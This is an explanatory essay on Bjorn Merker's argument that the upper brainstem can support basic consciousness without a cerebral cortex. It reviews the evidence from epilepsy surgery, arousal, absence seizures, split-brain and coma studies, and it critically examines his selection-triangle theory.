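# Merker's argument for consciousness without a cerebral cortex

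## What Merker claims and how his argument is built

Most neuroscientists regard the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as the part that produces conscious experience. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker disputed this, proposing that a much older system at the top of the brainstem can support a basic kind of experience by itself. If he is right, an animal or a child with no working cortex could still see, hear or feel something.

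The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Merker's paper with commentaries by other researchers and his long reply, in which he narrows some of his claims and states others more plainly. According to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*, nearly half of the 27 commentaries agreed with him that the inner workings of consciousness lie in the brainstem. Critics argued that the cortex would be at least partly responsible for even a basic form of experience.

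By 2007, neuroscientists already knew that consciousness depends on the brainstem in some way. Physiologists had known since the late 1940s that certain brainstem cells keep the cortex awake, and that damage to them can leave an animal comatose. On the usual, corticocentric view, the cortex, working with the thalamus, produces experience, and the brainstem only switches it on. Merker thought that few neuroscientists of his day would object to calling the cortex the organ of consciousness. He proposed that the brainstem also produces some experience itself.

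Doctors had built the corticocentric view into their practice. They routinely classified children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres, as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Doctors were sometimes surprised when parents asked for pain relief for a child who was crying during an invasive procedure. If Merker is right, the diagnosis wrongly assumes that consciousness requires a cortex. His argument also implies that nearly all vertebrates might feel something, since they share the same basic brainstem plan.

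### The parts of the brain involved

The basal ganglia, clusters of cells that help select actions, lie under the cortex, inside the hemispheres. The thalamus is below them. Its largest part, the dorsal thalamus, relays signals from the senses to the cortex and from one cortical area to another. The hypothalamus lies beneath the thalamus and regulates feeding, defense, sex, parenting and other motivated behavior. Both the thalamus and the hypothalamus belong to the diencephalon. Below the diencephalon is the midbrain, the short top section of the brainstem, which continues down to the spinal cord.

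Merker places his system in the midbrain and the lower part of the diencephalon, which together he calls the mesodiencephalon. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, aligns maps of space from vision, hearing and touch, and directs the eyes, head and body to targets. The periaqueductal gray, just beneath it, organizes defensive, sexual, vocal and pain-related behavior. The substantia nigra, also in the midbrain, carries the output of the basal ganglia to the colliculus. The zona incerta, a strip of mostly inhibitory cells under the thalamus, connects with about 50 other structures by his count, and he proposes that it resolves competition among them.

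Merker's argument relies heavily on the fact that no motor nerve starts from above the midbrain. Anything the cortex contributes to behavior therefore has to pass through the narrow tissue where the midbrain joins the diencephalon, and on the way the huge parallel activity of the hemispheres has to be reduced to roughly one act at a time. The region around this bottleneck is very old. Early ancestors of the vertebrates had a counterpart of the midbrain and diencephalon but, as far as anyone knows, no hemispheres above it. Merker infers that when the cortex later expanded, the older region could continue to integrate information for action, because the cortex only had to send its output down to it. This is a good argument about the control of behavior, but it leaves open where experience arises, since a brain could form its experiences upstream of the bottleneck and send only the decisions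 through.

Merker uses "brainstem" and "cortex" more broadly than standard anatomy does. "Brainstem" usually means the midbrain, pons and medulla, but Merker adds the diencephalon, so his "upper brainstem" includes the hypothalamus and the zona incerta. By "cortex" he means the cerebral cortex and the dorsal thalamus that exchanges signals with it, which he also calls the thalamocortical complex. Read literally, these definitions overlap, because the dorsal thalamus is part of the diencephalon, but he evidently means to exclude it from the brainstem. The basal ganglia fall under neither term. They can survive the removal of the cortex, and Merker grants that some of the behavior of animals without a cortex depends on them.

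### What "conscious" means here

The argument concerns phenomenal consciousness, which is having any experience at all. Even a vague feeling or a half-formed impulse to act counts, provided there is something it is like to have it. Merker thinks the upper brainstem can support a basic form, which he calls primary consciousness: the experience of a world, of a body in that world, and of needs. He means phenomenal consciousness with less content, not a state halfway between conscious and unconscious.

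Self-consciousness is the further awareness that one is having an experience. Merker treats it as one of many possible contents of consciousness, a luxury that only a few big-brained species have, and only occasionally. A person absorbed in a football match is still conscious, even without thinking about the fact that they are watching it. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, make the same distinction for feelings. Thinking "I am happy" requires some awareness of oneself as the one who is happy, while a conscious emotion may be only the raw feeling.

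Physiological wakefulness means only that someone's eyes open as part of a sleep-wake cycle, and it implies nothing about experience. Doctors need the concept because of the vegetative state, which Schiff (2005) describes as a wakeful appearance combined with behavioral unconsciousness. The word "behavioral" matters because a doctor can observe only that the patient gives no sign of awareness.

Merker borrows a four-line "scale of sentience" from Indian tradition to show how much his definition covers. Each line describes a richer state than the one before, and all four states count as conscious. In his reply, he suggests how far up the scale the brainstem could reach.

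| Line | What it describes | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| "This." | A bare sensation | The upper brainstem |
| "This is so." | A sensation with some definite content, such as the direction of a stimulus or the strength of an emotion | The upper brainstem |
| "I am affected by this which is so." | Something that matters to a subject | Possibly the upper brainstem; otherwise the thalamocortical complex |
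| "So this is I who am affected by this which is so." | Self-consciousness | The thalamocortical complex, in a few species |

The thalamocortical complex, on his account, also enriches the states that the brainstem could manage alone.

Critics disputed these distinctions straight away. Morin (2007), in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, objected that the definition excludes self-reflective thought, which would make the idea of consciousness without a cortex not very ground-breaking. Merker replied that the definition includes self-reflection, as the last line of the scale shows, and that scientists already accept only physiological wakefulness without a cortex. Merker's argument is the stronger one here. Coenen (2007) raised a more substantial objection in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, granting that the midbrain is crucial for being awake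 but holding that phenomenal consciousness seems to need the thalamocortical system.

Merker ties consciousness to a particular arrangement of neural parts, so his broad definition does not include everything that reacts to its surroundings. A jellyfish steers flexibly toward or away from things, but he sees no reason to credit it with experience. In his view, it lacks the right structure, and adding more nerve cells of the same kind would not make it conscious.

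### How cortex and brainstem might divide the work

A diagram early in the paper shows four possible arrangements. In all four, the brainstem sends the cortex the activation it needs for normal waking function.

The simplest possibility is that connections between cortical areas are enough to produce experience. In a variant, these areas communicate through a relay below the cortex, such as the dorsal thalamus, but integration still happens in the cortex. Merker calls both views corticocentric. They differ less than they appear to in the drawing, because he elsewhere counts the dorsal thalamus as part of the "cortex."

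In the diagram's next arrangement, the brainstem plays an essential part in producing experience, together with the cortex. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper held this view. In the 1950s they proposed that a "centrencephalic system" in the upper brainstem integrates the work of both hemispheres. In the last arrangement, the brainstem alone produces primary consciousness.

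Merker accepts both of these brainstem arrangements, for different brains. He holds that the brainstem works with the cortex when there is one and carries on in a simpler way when the cortex is missing. Penfield and Jasper, by contrast, denied that their system functions independently of the cortex.

### The argument in four premises

Merker does not number his steps, and his evidence runs from lancelets to epilepsy. The argument comes down to something like this:

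1. Experience has a job to do. An animal must keep settling which target to pursue, which action to take and which need to serve, and it does better if these choices can constrain one another (he calls this three-way interaction the selection triangle). A brain can arrange this by running a model of its body within a world, and a brain that runs such a model in the right format is conscious. This premise is mainly conceptual.
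2. The midbrain and its neighbors in the diencephalon have the connections that such a model needs. This is empirical, although anatomists can trace the connections without thereby showing that they implement the model.
3. Mammals still behave in an organized, motivated way, under the guidance of their senses, after surgeons remove their cortex. This is empirical.
4. Children with hydranencephaly behave as if they were conscious, responding to people and events with what looks like pleasure or distress. This is empirical as a description of behavior. It becomes partly conceptual once "as if" drops out.

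From these he concludes that the upper brainstem can support experience without a cortex.

The argument depends philosophically mostly on its opening premise, which contains two separate ideas. The first is a claim about efficiency, that a shared model saves an animal effort. Engineers could in principle test this by building controllers with and without such a model. The second is a different kind of claim, that running the model amounts to having experience. In his reply, Merker calls this the key to his whole proposal. He holds that a brain that nests a map of the body inside a map of the world, around a shared point of origin, is conscious "by virtue of that very arrangement itself." He reasons that the arrangement puts a subject in the presence of something other than itself, and he takes this one-sided perspective to be the main mark of consciousness.

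Merker says he does not expect readers to accept this on his word. They have some reason to hesitate, because someone could agree with him about the wiring, the animals and the children's behavior and still conclude that the midbrain controls behavior very well but unconsciously. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt took roughly that position in his commentary on Merker, suggesting that animals without a cortex may orient and react without any awareness.

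Merker agrees that behavior alone cannot establish consciousness. Plants respond to their surroundings, and so does a heating system with a thermostat. He writes that the distinction between conscious and nonconscious ultimately depends on whether a working neural mechanism of consciousness is present. In his argument, the animals and children show that the mechanism keeps working without the cortex, and the claim that it is a mechanism of consciousness comes from his theory.

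Merker also has a second argument, which does not depend on the selection triangle. Nobody doubts that humans in general are conscious, and neurologists ordinarily take responsiveness in a brain-damaged person as a sign of awareness. If children with hydranencephaly pass the same tests, it would be consistent to draw the same conclusion about them. Merker provisionally extends this reasoning to other mammals because they closely resemble us in anatomy, physiology and behavior. This clinical argument is less ambitious than the theoretical one and probably stronger. It also keeps his overall case from being circular. The theory predicts that the children are conscious, so their behavior can support the theory only if there are independent grounds for treating it as evidence of consciousness.

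### A strong claim and a weaker one

Merker's stronger claim is that the upper brainstem is sufficient for some experience. His weaker claim is that the upper brainstem helps constitute the ordinary experience of people with an intact cortex, so any theory limited to the thalamocortical complex leaves out part of the mechanism. The paper's title comes from the stronger claim, and its abstract ends with the weaker one.

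Neither claim implies the other. A fish's midbrain might give it experiences even if the cortex had taken over that role entirely in humans. Or the human cortex might need the midbrain to produce experience, yet the midbrain might produce none once the cortex is gone, which is close to what Penfield and Jasper believed. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. Animals and children without a cortex bear most directly on the strong claim, while the weaker claim needs evidence about what the midbrain does when the cortex is present.

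The weaker claim also depends on what it means to "help constitute" experience. Oxygen is necessary for human consciousness, but nobody thinks experience is partly made of oxygen. Paul and colleagues note that researchers have to distinguish brain activity directly associated with consciousness from prerequisites that only gate access to it, and that they still disagree about how to do so. A midbrain that influences which signals reach awareness could be either. Closer To Truth's *Merker’s Midbrain-Centered Reality Space* says the evidence in the paper does not settle the question, which seems right.

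In his reply, Merker assumes that the contents of adult human consciousness are largely products of the thalamocortical complex, including the three-dimensional world of solid objects that people see. He suggests that the midbrain's own picture of the same scene might consist of moving points against visual noise. If that picture were projected over the cortical one, the viewer might not notice any difference without a specially designed test. He thinks the midbrain also contributes to adult experience by sending the thalamus signals that help determine which of several rival contents a person becomes aware of. In this sense he calls it the "base" of the human mechanism. He expects the midbrain's own contents to make up more of the experience of animals with a smaller thalamocortical complex.

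Merker says that many commentators misread his question. He was asking whether a lamprey might conceivably be conscious, and what would follow for theories of consciousness if it were. He was not trying to explain adult human consciousness. A lamprey is a jawless fish with no neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex, but the roof of its midbrain combines information from several senses. Merker describes his answer as one conceivable and still tentative "yes."

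Merker claims less in his reply than in parts of the original paper, where the abstract refers to "the evidence that children born without a cortex are conscious." In the reply he says only that the brainstem might be capable of supporting experience when the cortex is lost before birth. This cautious claim is much easier to defend, since it takes less evidence to show that something is conceivable than to show that it happens. It may still be enough for some practical purposes. A doctor deciding whether to give a child with hydranencephaly an anesthetic does not need proof that the child feels pain. On medical ethics, Merker asks for little more than that nobody start by assuming awareness is impossible without a cortex.

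## Evidence from epilepsy surgery and the study of arousal

Merker presents his proposal as an update of one that Penfield and Jasper made in the 1950s. Until the late 1940s, most researchers assumed that the cortex produced consciousness and controlled its own sleep and waking. Experiments on cats then showed that the cortex did not control its own sleep and waking, and Penfield and Jasper asked whether the assumption about consciousness was also wrong.

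### The discovery of an arousal system

The experiments relied on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the cortex's electrical activity. The EEG shows large, slow waves in deep sleep, when many cortical cells fire in step, and small, fast waves when an animal is alert.

In the 1930s the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the brains of cats at different levels. In *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022) treat these experiments as the start of rigorous work on arousal. After a cut through the midbrain, the cortex produced slow waves like those of sleep. After a cut between the brain and the spinal cord, the cortex kept its normal cycle of sleep and waking. Bremer thought that sensory input kept the cortex awake, since the lower cut spared more of the sensory nerves from the head.

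Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun reached a different explanation in 1949, partly by accident. According to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, they meant to stimulate a bundle of fibers from the cerebellum to study how the cerebellum inhibits the motor cortex. Those fibers pass through the reticular formation, a loose network of cells in the core of the brainstem, and the electrode stimulated that instead. The anesthetized cats' slow brain waves changed to the fast activity of an alert animal. This happened in every cortical region, and with stronger stimulation it continued after the current stopped.

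Moruzzi and Magoun could produce the effect by stimulating a zone that stretches from the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem, up to the thalamus. Destroying the tegmentum, the central part of the midbrain, abolished the effect, but damaging the midbrain's sides and underside did not. They concluded that they had been stimulating a pathway that runs parallel to the main sensory one, and they called it the ascending reticular activating system. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* recounts that Magoun and his collaborators later made cats and macaques comatose by damaging the system's upward connections.

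The idea lasted. Marshall's biography *Horace Winchell Magoun* (2024) describes the accepted picture as an arousal system between the incoming sensory channels and the brain's outputs to muscles, glands and organs. Scientific American's *The Footprints of Consciousness* calls the brainstem "the brain's light switch."

But the original stimulation was crude. Grady and colleagues point out that Moruzzi and Magoun stimulated large parts of the brainstem at 50 to 300 pulses per second, far faster than most cells there fire. Stimulating many other brain regions, or even nerves outside the brain, can also rouse an animal, so rousing it does not show that the stimulated cells normally keep it awake. The lesions are better evidence that they do. Even so, some animals with a cut midbrain regained fast cortical activity and a daily rhythm over the following month, so the forebrain can apparently become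 active in other ways.

The EEG is also an imperfect measure of wakefulness. Fast cortical activity and wakeful behavior usually occur together, but they are distinct, and the French sleep researcher Michel Jouvet complained in *Neurophysiology of the States of Sleep* that his colleagues used the terms interchangeably. The EEG is even less suited to testing Merker's argument, because it shows the brainstem's effect on the cortex. If the brainstem had some experience of its own, Moruzzi and Magoun's electrodes would have been in the wrong place to detect it.

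### Removing cortex from patients who were awake

Penfield and Jasper worked together at the Montreal Neurological Institute, where they treated severe epilepsy by removing the part of the cortex where the seizures began. Their 1954 book, *Epilepsy and the Functional Anatomy of the Human Brain*, draws on about 750 operations.

The surgeons operated under local anesthesia, so the patient stayed awake and could talk. Before removing anything, they stimulated points on the exposed cortex with a weak current and asked the patient what happened, to learn which areas they had to spare. Then they cut out the diseased tissue while continuing to talk with the patient.

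Merker redraws three of the largest removals on a single outline of the brain. Two took tissue from the back of the right hemisphere and one from the front of the left, and all three extended to the midline. None of the patients lost consciousness, even while the surgeon was removing the tissue. Penfield and Jasper made the same observation about hemispherectomy, the removal of the cortex of an entire hemisphere. In their view, the operation deprived the patient of certain kinds of information and certain abilities, but not of consciousness.

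They concluded that the brain's highest level of integration lay below the cortex, in the centrencephalic system. They left its boundaries vague, but it seems to have included the midbrain reticular formation and the "nonspecific" thalamic nuclei, which they regarded as an extension of that formation. In 1947 they had also described patients with damage to the inner wall of the diencephalon who could remain unconscious for long periods without being paralyzed. Their limbs still moved to adjust their posture or in response to something painful.

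Merker sums up their idea in the phrase "anatomically subcortical but functionally supra-cortical." The phrase sounds paradoxical only because "higher" has two meanings. The cortex is higher in cognitive sophistication, since it does the detailed work of recognizing a face or planning a sentence. But a system can be higher in the chain of control without being more sophisticated. For example, someone may resolve to keep a hand in ice water and then pull it out when the pain gets bad enough. If a structure below the cortex causes the hand to withdraw, it has overridden the cortex, at least for a moment.

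This distinction is sensible and makes the theory easier to believe as an account of control, but Penfield and Jasper needed a further argument to show that experience happens in the controlling system. They also held that the system normally works by using various cortical areas, a restriction that Merker drops.

### What the removals can show

If consciousness requires some cortex but no particular part of it, a patient could lose any one part and stay conscious because of the cortex that remained. One patient could lose the back of the right hemisphere, another the left frontal lobe, and a third an entire hemisphere. Across many patients, surgeons could remove every part of the cortex without ever seeing a conscious patient who had none.

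The operations therefore show that many individual regions of cortex are unnecessary for consciousness, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Merker eventually wants. This is a problem for theories that place consciousness in a single spot on one side of the cortex. It is less of a problem for a theory on which any sufficiently large and well-connected network of cortex is enough, because every one of these patients still had such a network. Even a hemispherectomy leaves the opposite hemisphere. Surgeons also generally perform it on hemispheres that are already badly diseased, so the healthy side may have taken over some of their functions before the operation.

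The evidence that patients remained conscious was fairly informal. Tucker, Luu and Johnson (2022), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of implicit and explicit memory in the process of consciousness*, are sympathetic to brainstem theories, but they note that consciousness was unimpaired "at least to the neurosurgeon's impression." A patient who was chatting with the surgeon was almost certainly conscious, but the surgeon could easily miss a change in what the patient was conscious of, and the patient might miss it too. Speech depends on the cortex, so the patients could only report their experience by using the cortex they had left. Their reports therefore can't show what the brainstem would have experienced without it.

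Sattin, Leonardi and Picozzi (2019), in *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem*, add similar cases of patients who remained conscious after losing large areas of frontal cortex or a whole hemisphere, or after severe damage to the thalamus on both sides. They also mention a well-known case of a man whose brain was severely distorted by fluid. They acknowledge the objection that his cortex may have kept working in its unusual shape, and that the other lesions may have missed the areas that matter for consciousness.

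People who lost cortical function on both sides would be more telling cases, and the evidence from adults goes against Merker, at least on the surface. He accepts that massive damage to both hemispheres typically leaves an adult in a vegetative state. The neurosurgeon John French, who worked with Magoun, studied a few patients with prolonged loss of consciousness. According to *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, some had damage to the upper brainstem or its connections, but in others an infection had destroyed the entire cortex.

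Merker answers that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives a great deal of input from the cortex and might stop working properly if it suddenly lost that input, even if it were physically intact. This is plausible, so the vegetative state can't by itself prove that consciousness is cortical. But damage to the brainstem also disrupts the cortex, so a coma after a brainstem stroke can't prove that consciousness is in the brainstem.

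### The argument from absence seizures

Absence seizures gave Penfield and Jasper a more specific reason to look below the cortex. In an absence seizure, a person suddenly stops responding and stares blankly, usually for a few seconds. They typically stay upright and may keep moving or talking automatically. Then they resume what they were doing, with no memory of the gap. In its pure form the seizure consists of almost nothing except this lapse, so Penfield and Jasper called it "a unique opportunity" to study the brain basis of consciousness.

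During the seizure, the EEG shows a spike followed by a slow wave, about three times a second, over both hemispheres. Penfield and Jasper were struck that the discharges seemed to start in both hemispheres together, down to the very first abnormal spike, and to stop together. A seizure that began at one point in the cortex should take some time to reach the other side. A central source connected to both hemispheres would explain why neither side came first.

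Their surgical experience supported the same conclusion. They adjusted the current to avoid causing seizures, but over hundreds of operations their stimulation of the cortex accidentally produced every variety except the absence seizure, whose full EEG pattern they never saw. Jasper and a colleague had, however, evoked that pattern in cats by stimulating the midline of the thalamus.

Penfield still held this view at the end of his career. In *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), a lecture that he gave in Munich in 1970, he said that an epileptic discharge in "centrally placed gray matter" can stop the mechanism that serves the mind while other brain mechanisms continue. The person then becomes an automaton. The automatic speech is interesting in this connection, because it implies that parts of the cortex are doing organized work during the lapse. Cortical activity of that kind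 is evidently not enough for normal consciousness. (It is harder to say that the person experiences nothing at all, since they could have had some experience and forgotten it.)

Both main pieces of evidence were weaker than they looked. The surgeon never triggered an absence seizure from the cortex, but this is only moderately informative because the patients had a different kind of epilepsy and the surgeon was trying not to trigger seizures. The simultaneous start of absence seizures was better evidence, but it depended on how precisely an EEG could measure timing and location.

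In a 2005 review that Merker cites, Hanneke Meeren and colleagues argued that absence seizures start in the cortex. They had recorded from many points in the brains of rats with an inherited tendency to these seizures. The discharge began in a small patch of cortex that receives touch signals from around the mouth. This patch led the thalamus for roughly the first half second, then cortex and thalamus drove each other. The activity spread across the cortex within milliseconds, fast enough to look simultaneous on a coarser recording.

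This work was done in rats, so it does not settle where every human absence seizure begins. But neurologists no longer accept that the centrencephalic system explains generalized seizures. They now usually describe an absence seizure as a disturbance of the loop between cortex and thalamus, in which the cortex may well start the discharge and the thalamus helps to sustain it. The older theory deserves some credit for drawing their attention to the thalamus.

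Merker says that modern work has added qualifications but that the idea of "upper brainstem involvement" in absence epilepsy has held up. This is true if the upper brainstem includes the thalamus, as it did for Penfield and Jasper. But Merker generally groups the dorsal thalamus, which includes the midline nuclei that Jasper stimulated, with the cortex. By that grouping, absence epilepsy is mostly a disturbance of the thalamocortical complex, so it gives little support to a system centered on the midbrain. Merker also points to lapses resembling absence seizures in children with hydranencephaly, which would be harder to explain as thalamocortical disturbances if the children have no working cortex.

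### Early critics and the split brain

The centrencephalic theory was controversial from the start. Its best-known opponent, the British neurologist Francis Walshe, argued against it in *The Brain-Stem Conceived as the “Highest Level” of Function*, whose full title links Penfield's system to the "automatic apparatus" that William Carpenter had described in 1850. Another article from the dispute, *Consciousness and the Highest Cerebral Centres, with Remarks on the Penfield-Walshe Controversy*, opens with the question of why a patient in deep coma does not move. Many people would answer that the patient is unconscious, assuming that the brain's motor centers stay inactive without commands from a center for the mind.

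If a lesion in the upper brainstem stops both movement and awareness, it may have destroyed a system that coordinates the rest of the brain, but it may equally have removed the arousal that the rest of the brain needs to function. The centrencephalic theory therefore needs evidence that the upper brainstem contains such a coordinating system.

From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested split-brain patients. To control these patients' epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, but left the brainstem undivided. When the researchers flashed a picture to the left of where a patient was looking, so that it reached only the right hemisphere, the patient would often say they had seen nothing, yet could pick out the matching object with their left hand.

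If the upper brainstem pooled the detailed contents of both hemispheres, the speaking hemisphere should have been able to access the picture that way, but usually it couldn't. So what the brainstem integrates does not seem to include that sort of detail in a form the patient can report.

This doesn't refute every version of the theory. Split-brain patients fall asleep and wake up as one person, and in daily life they mostly act as one. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported two patients who could use either hand to indicate that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in their field of view. However, they could not compare pictures across the two halves of that field. A shared brainstem might explain some of this unity, but so might the smaller connections that remain, or the body that both hemispheres share. The results fit the view that the brainstem coordinates attention and action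 better than they fit the view that it assembles all of a person's experience. Merker's later position allows for this, since he assigns most of the contents of adult human consciousness to the thalamocortical complex.

### Where brainstem damage causes coma

Since 1949, researchers have narrowed down which part of the brainstem is needed for wakefulness. Grady and colleagues review most of the experiments described below.

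| Damage | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut across the pons just above the roots of the trigeminal nerve, which serves the face | Cats | Coma |
| Cut just below those roots | Cats | No coma |
| Destruction of the midbrain tegmentum | Cats | EEG typical of coma |
| Destruction of the sides and upper part of the midbrain | Cats | No such EEG |
| Destruction of nearly all of the thalamus | Rats | Normal amounts of sleep and waking |
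| Damage centered on the tegmentum of the upper pons | Stroke patients | Coma |

The cuts around the trigeminal nerve at first seemed to support Bremer's idea that sensory input keeps the brain awake. Other researchers then cut at a slightly different angle, which separated the nerve from the brain but spared more of the tissue above it. The cats became comatose only after a second lesion further forward. Wakefulness evidently depended more on this tissue than on signals from the face.

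Studies of patients point to almost the same place. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes how Josef Parvizi and Antonio Damasio examined scans of 47 people with brainstem strokes and linked coma to damage in the upper pons, even when the midbrain was unharmed. David Fischer and colleagues then compared brainstem lesions that had caused coma with those that had not. The area most closely associated with coma was about two cubic millimeters. Grady and colleagues say that this part of the brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single small lesion can cause coma.

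Nobody has identified the cells that wakefulness depends on. One candidate is the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the upper pons. Researchers made rats comatose by injecting a toxin there, but the toxin also killed nearby cells. Several other groups have destroyed the nucleus on both sides in studies of taste and breathing without reporting any coma. Studies using drugs and genetic tools have also not found any single neurotransmitter that is necessary for wakefulness.

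Magoun thought that the brainstem woke the cortex mainly through the thalamus. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of Disorders of Consciousness* describes more recent evidence for a route through the basal forebrain, a region in front of the hypothalamus. In one experiment, cats that had lost almost their entire thalamus were awake and moving within one to three days, although their EEG, which records cortical activity, did not return to a normal waking pattern until day ten.

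Although brainstem damage can cause coma, the coma studies don't provide positive evidence for Merker's theory. The critical area is mostly in the pons, whereas he places his core system higher, in the midbrain and diencephalon. Lesions in the upper midbrain, which contains the colliculus, did not produce the EEG of coma. His theory can accommodate this result, since he thinks that losing the colliculus impoverishes an animal's choice of targets without disabling the whole system.

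### Enabling experience and constituting it

Merker's weaker claim is true only if the upper brainstem helps constitute experience, rather than merely enabling it as oxygen does. Losing something that does either can end experience, so a lesion that causes coma does not show whether the damaged tissue helped constitute experience or only enabled it.

Jouvet took the enabling view in *Coma and other disorders of consciousness*. He held that the reticular system is essential for waking but not enough for normal perception, which also needs an intact thalamocortical system. *When does consciousness arise* defends a subcortical theory and points out that damage to the arousal system causes coma or a vegetative state, while severe but selective damage to the cortex leaves people awake and emotionally responsive.

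The asymmetry is real, but the comparison depends on the cortical lesions being selective. A tiny lesion in the pons can deprive the entire forebrain of the input that keeps it awake, while a selective lesion of the cortex leaves the rest of the cortex working. One would also expect a switch to be small, just as a fuse is much smaller than the house whose lights go out when it blows.

Stimulating the brainstem does not settle the matter either. Sattin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers anesthetized rats, stimulated a reticular nucleus in the pons and then flashed lights at them. After the stimulation, cells in two cortical areas interacted more strongly when the lights flashed. The experimenters thought that the nucleus modulates the state of the cortex and helps it integrate sensory information. Sattin and colleagues suggest that it might act more like the key that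 starts a car. On either interpretation, the brainstem could be helping the cortex produce experience without having any itself.

In Tucker and colleagues' theory, the brainstem does more than enable experience. Experience emerges from the whole system, from the brainstem up to the cortex, and the lower levels shape the feelings and background meanings that surround whatever a person is attending to. Lesion studies could in principle support this, but they would have to show that damage to the upper brainstem changes an awake person's experience in some specific way that drowsiness or a poorly activated cortex would not explain. The coma studies were designed to find out whether a patient wakes up, and a patient in a coma can't describe a change in experience.

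## The theory: why an acting animal would need experience

Merker needs a reason to think that the upper brainstem does more than keep the cortex awake, and he looks for one in the choices an animal faces whenever it moves. He reasons that a very complex nervous system could work without any experience. Since some nervous systems do have experience, he infers that experience probably does something useful for them.

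This is suggestive but not conclusive, because experience could be a side effect of something else that is useful. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of hemoglobin, and the redness does nothing for the animal. Merker has to name a job that brains need to do and explain why doing it would involve experience, and he does the first much better than the second.

### Three choices that depend on one another

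An animal rarely finds food, shelter and mates in the same place, and it can usually pursue only one at a time. Ethologists, who study animal behavior, have long treated this as a scheduling problem, and roboticists later took it up under the name "action selection." Merker adds that the choice depends on the animal's surroundings and body as well as its needs. The things that could satisfy those needs are scattered and keep moving, and their locations and the animal's posture, direction of movement and limited energy all affect which opportunity is worth taking.

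This is why Merker joins needs, targets and actions in his selection triangle: the best choice of each depends on the other two.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an animal's hunger is 0.8 and its thirst is 0.6. Reaching food takes 0.5 in effort, reaching water takes 0.1, and the value of a choice is the need it satisfies minus the effort. If the animal ranks its needs first, it goes to the food and gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If it weighs needs and effort together, it goes to the water and gains 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A rule of always going to the nearest target would also lead it to the water here, but the animal would keep going there even after its thirst had fallen to 0.1, when it would gain nothing.

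The body's position can reverse the choice. If the animal is already running toward the food, the effort of finishing the trip might subtract only 0.2 from the food's value, while the effort of stopping and turning back might subtract 0.4 from the water's. The food is then worth 0.6 and the water 0.2.

This is a good argument against making the three choices in a fixed order, but it doesn't yet involve consciousness, since a pocket calculator could do these sums. Merker also describes the benefit of choosing jointly as "savings," which can be misleading, because the animal saves time and effort while its brain may have to work harder. With ten targets, ten actions and five needs, a brain that ranks each list separately has 25 items to consider, but there are 500 possible combinations. Merker grants that the three kinds of choice can each influence behavior independently, so he needs a further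 reason to think that brains combine them, and that they do so in a format related to experience.

### A body inside a world

In the example, the effort each action required was given, but a real brain has to work it out from signals that are hard to compare. Signals from the eye depend on where light falls on the retina, signals from the muscles and joints depend on lengths and angles, and hunger depends on the body's chemistry. To judge how many steps away the water is, the brain has to translate some of these signals into the terms of others.

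When an animal turns its eyes to the right, the image slides to the left across the retina, even if nothing outside has moved. Merker thinks this became a serious problem when the ancestors of vertebrates evolved mobile eyes that form images. Reflexes help by turning the eyes against the movement of the head and then quickly resetting them, so that the image blurs only during the resets. But once the eyes can turn, a given spot on the retina no longer corresponds to a fixed direction from the head, so the brain has to correct the visual map before lining it up with hearing or touch.

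Merker's proposed solution is what he calls an analog simulation, a model whose layout corresponds to the layout of what it represents, as on a map. The model places a stand-in for the body inside a stand-in for the surrounding world, and both use the same coordinates. The brain corrects the model for the animal's own movements, so the modeled world stays still when the eyes turn. Signals about the animal's needs give some targets priority over others, and the result steers the eyes, head and body. In Merker's view, an animal with such a model experiences a world that seems real, a body in that world, and feelings that reflect its needs.

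Merker uses "simulation" to mean a model that tracks the present state of the world, the body and the animal's needs, and he explicitly excludes imagining from it. The model resembles the instruments in a cockpit, which show where the plane is now, rather than a flight simulator, in which a pilot can rehearse a landing. Fantasy, planning and trying out actions in the mind require additional brain structures, and he thinks they depend on the basic model. An animal could therefore have the kind of experience he describes without being able to imagine anything.

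Merker had approached the same idea from a different direction in *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), which starts from the observation that people experience a stable world but not the many corrections their brains make for movements of the eyes and head. He proposes that the need for a stable arena in which to act was the evolutionary pressure that led to consciousness. *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*, a commentary on the paper, considers possible objections to this claim and what it would imply for artificial agents.

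This contrast suggests that experience corresponds to the finished picture, after the brain has made its corrections, rather than to the work of producing it. However, this doesn't favor the midbrain, since the cortex also gets information about the body's movements and could hold the finished picture itself.

Merker also overstates how much an animal needs the model. He writes that an animal can't get the benefits of joint choice without bringing the three domains into a common coordinate space. But it could in principle learn by trial and error which action works best for each combination of signals, without a model of its body in the world. The model would still give it an advantage, perhaps a large one, mainly in situations it had never met before, such as finding a familiar kind of food in an unfamiliar place.

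### Why the midbrain

If a brain contains such a model, it might be anywhere. Merker looks for it in the midbrain mainly because there is a bottleneck below the hemispheres, where their parallel activity has to be reduced to roughly one act at a time before it can affect behavior.

In *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013), Merker estimates that the roughly 20 billion cells in the human neocortex can affect behavior only through about 100,000 motor neurons, a ratio of 200,000 to one. The old machinery for integrating behavior was already at this bottleneck, in the region where signals from the eye arrived. Merker thinks the sense of smell, and later the cortex, could simply send signals backward into that machinery.

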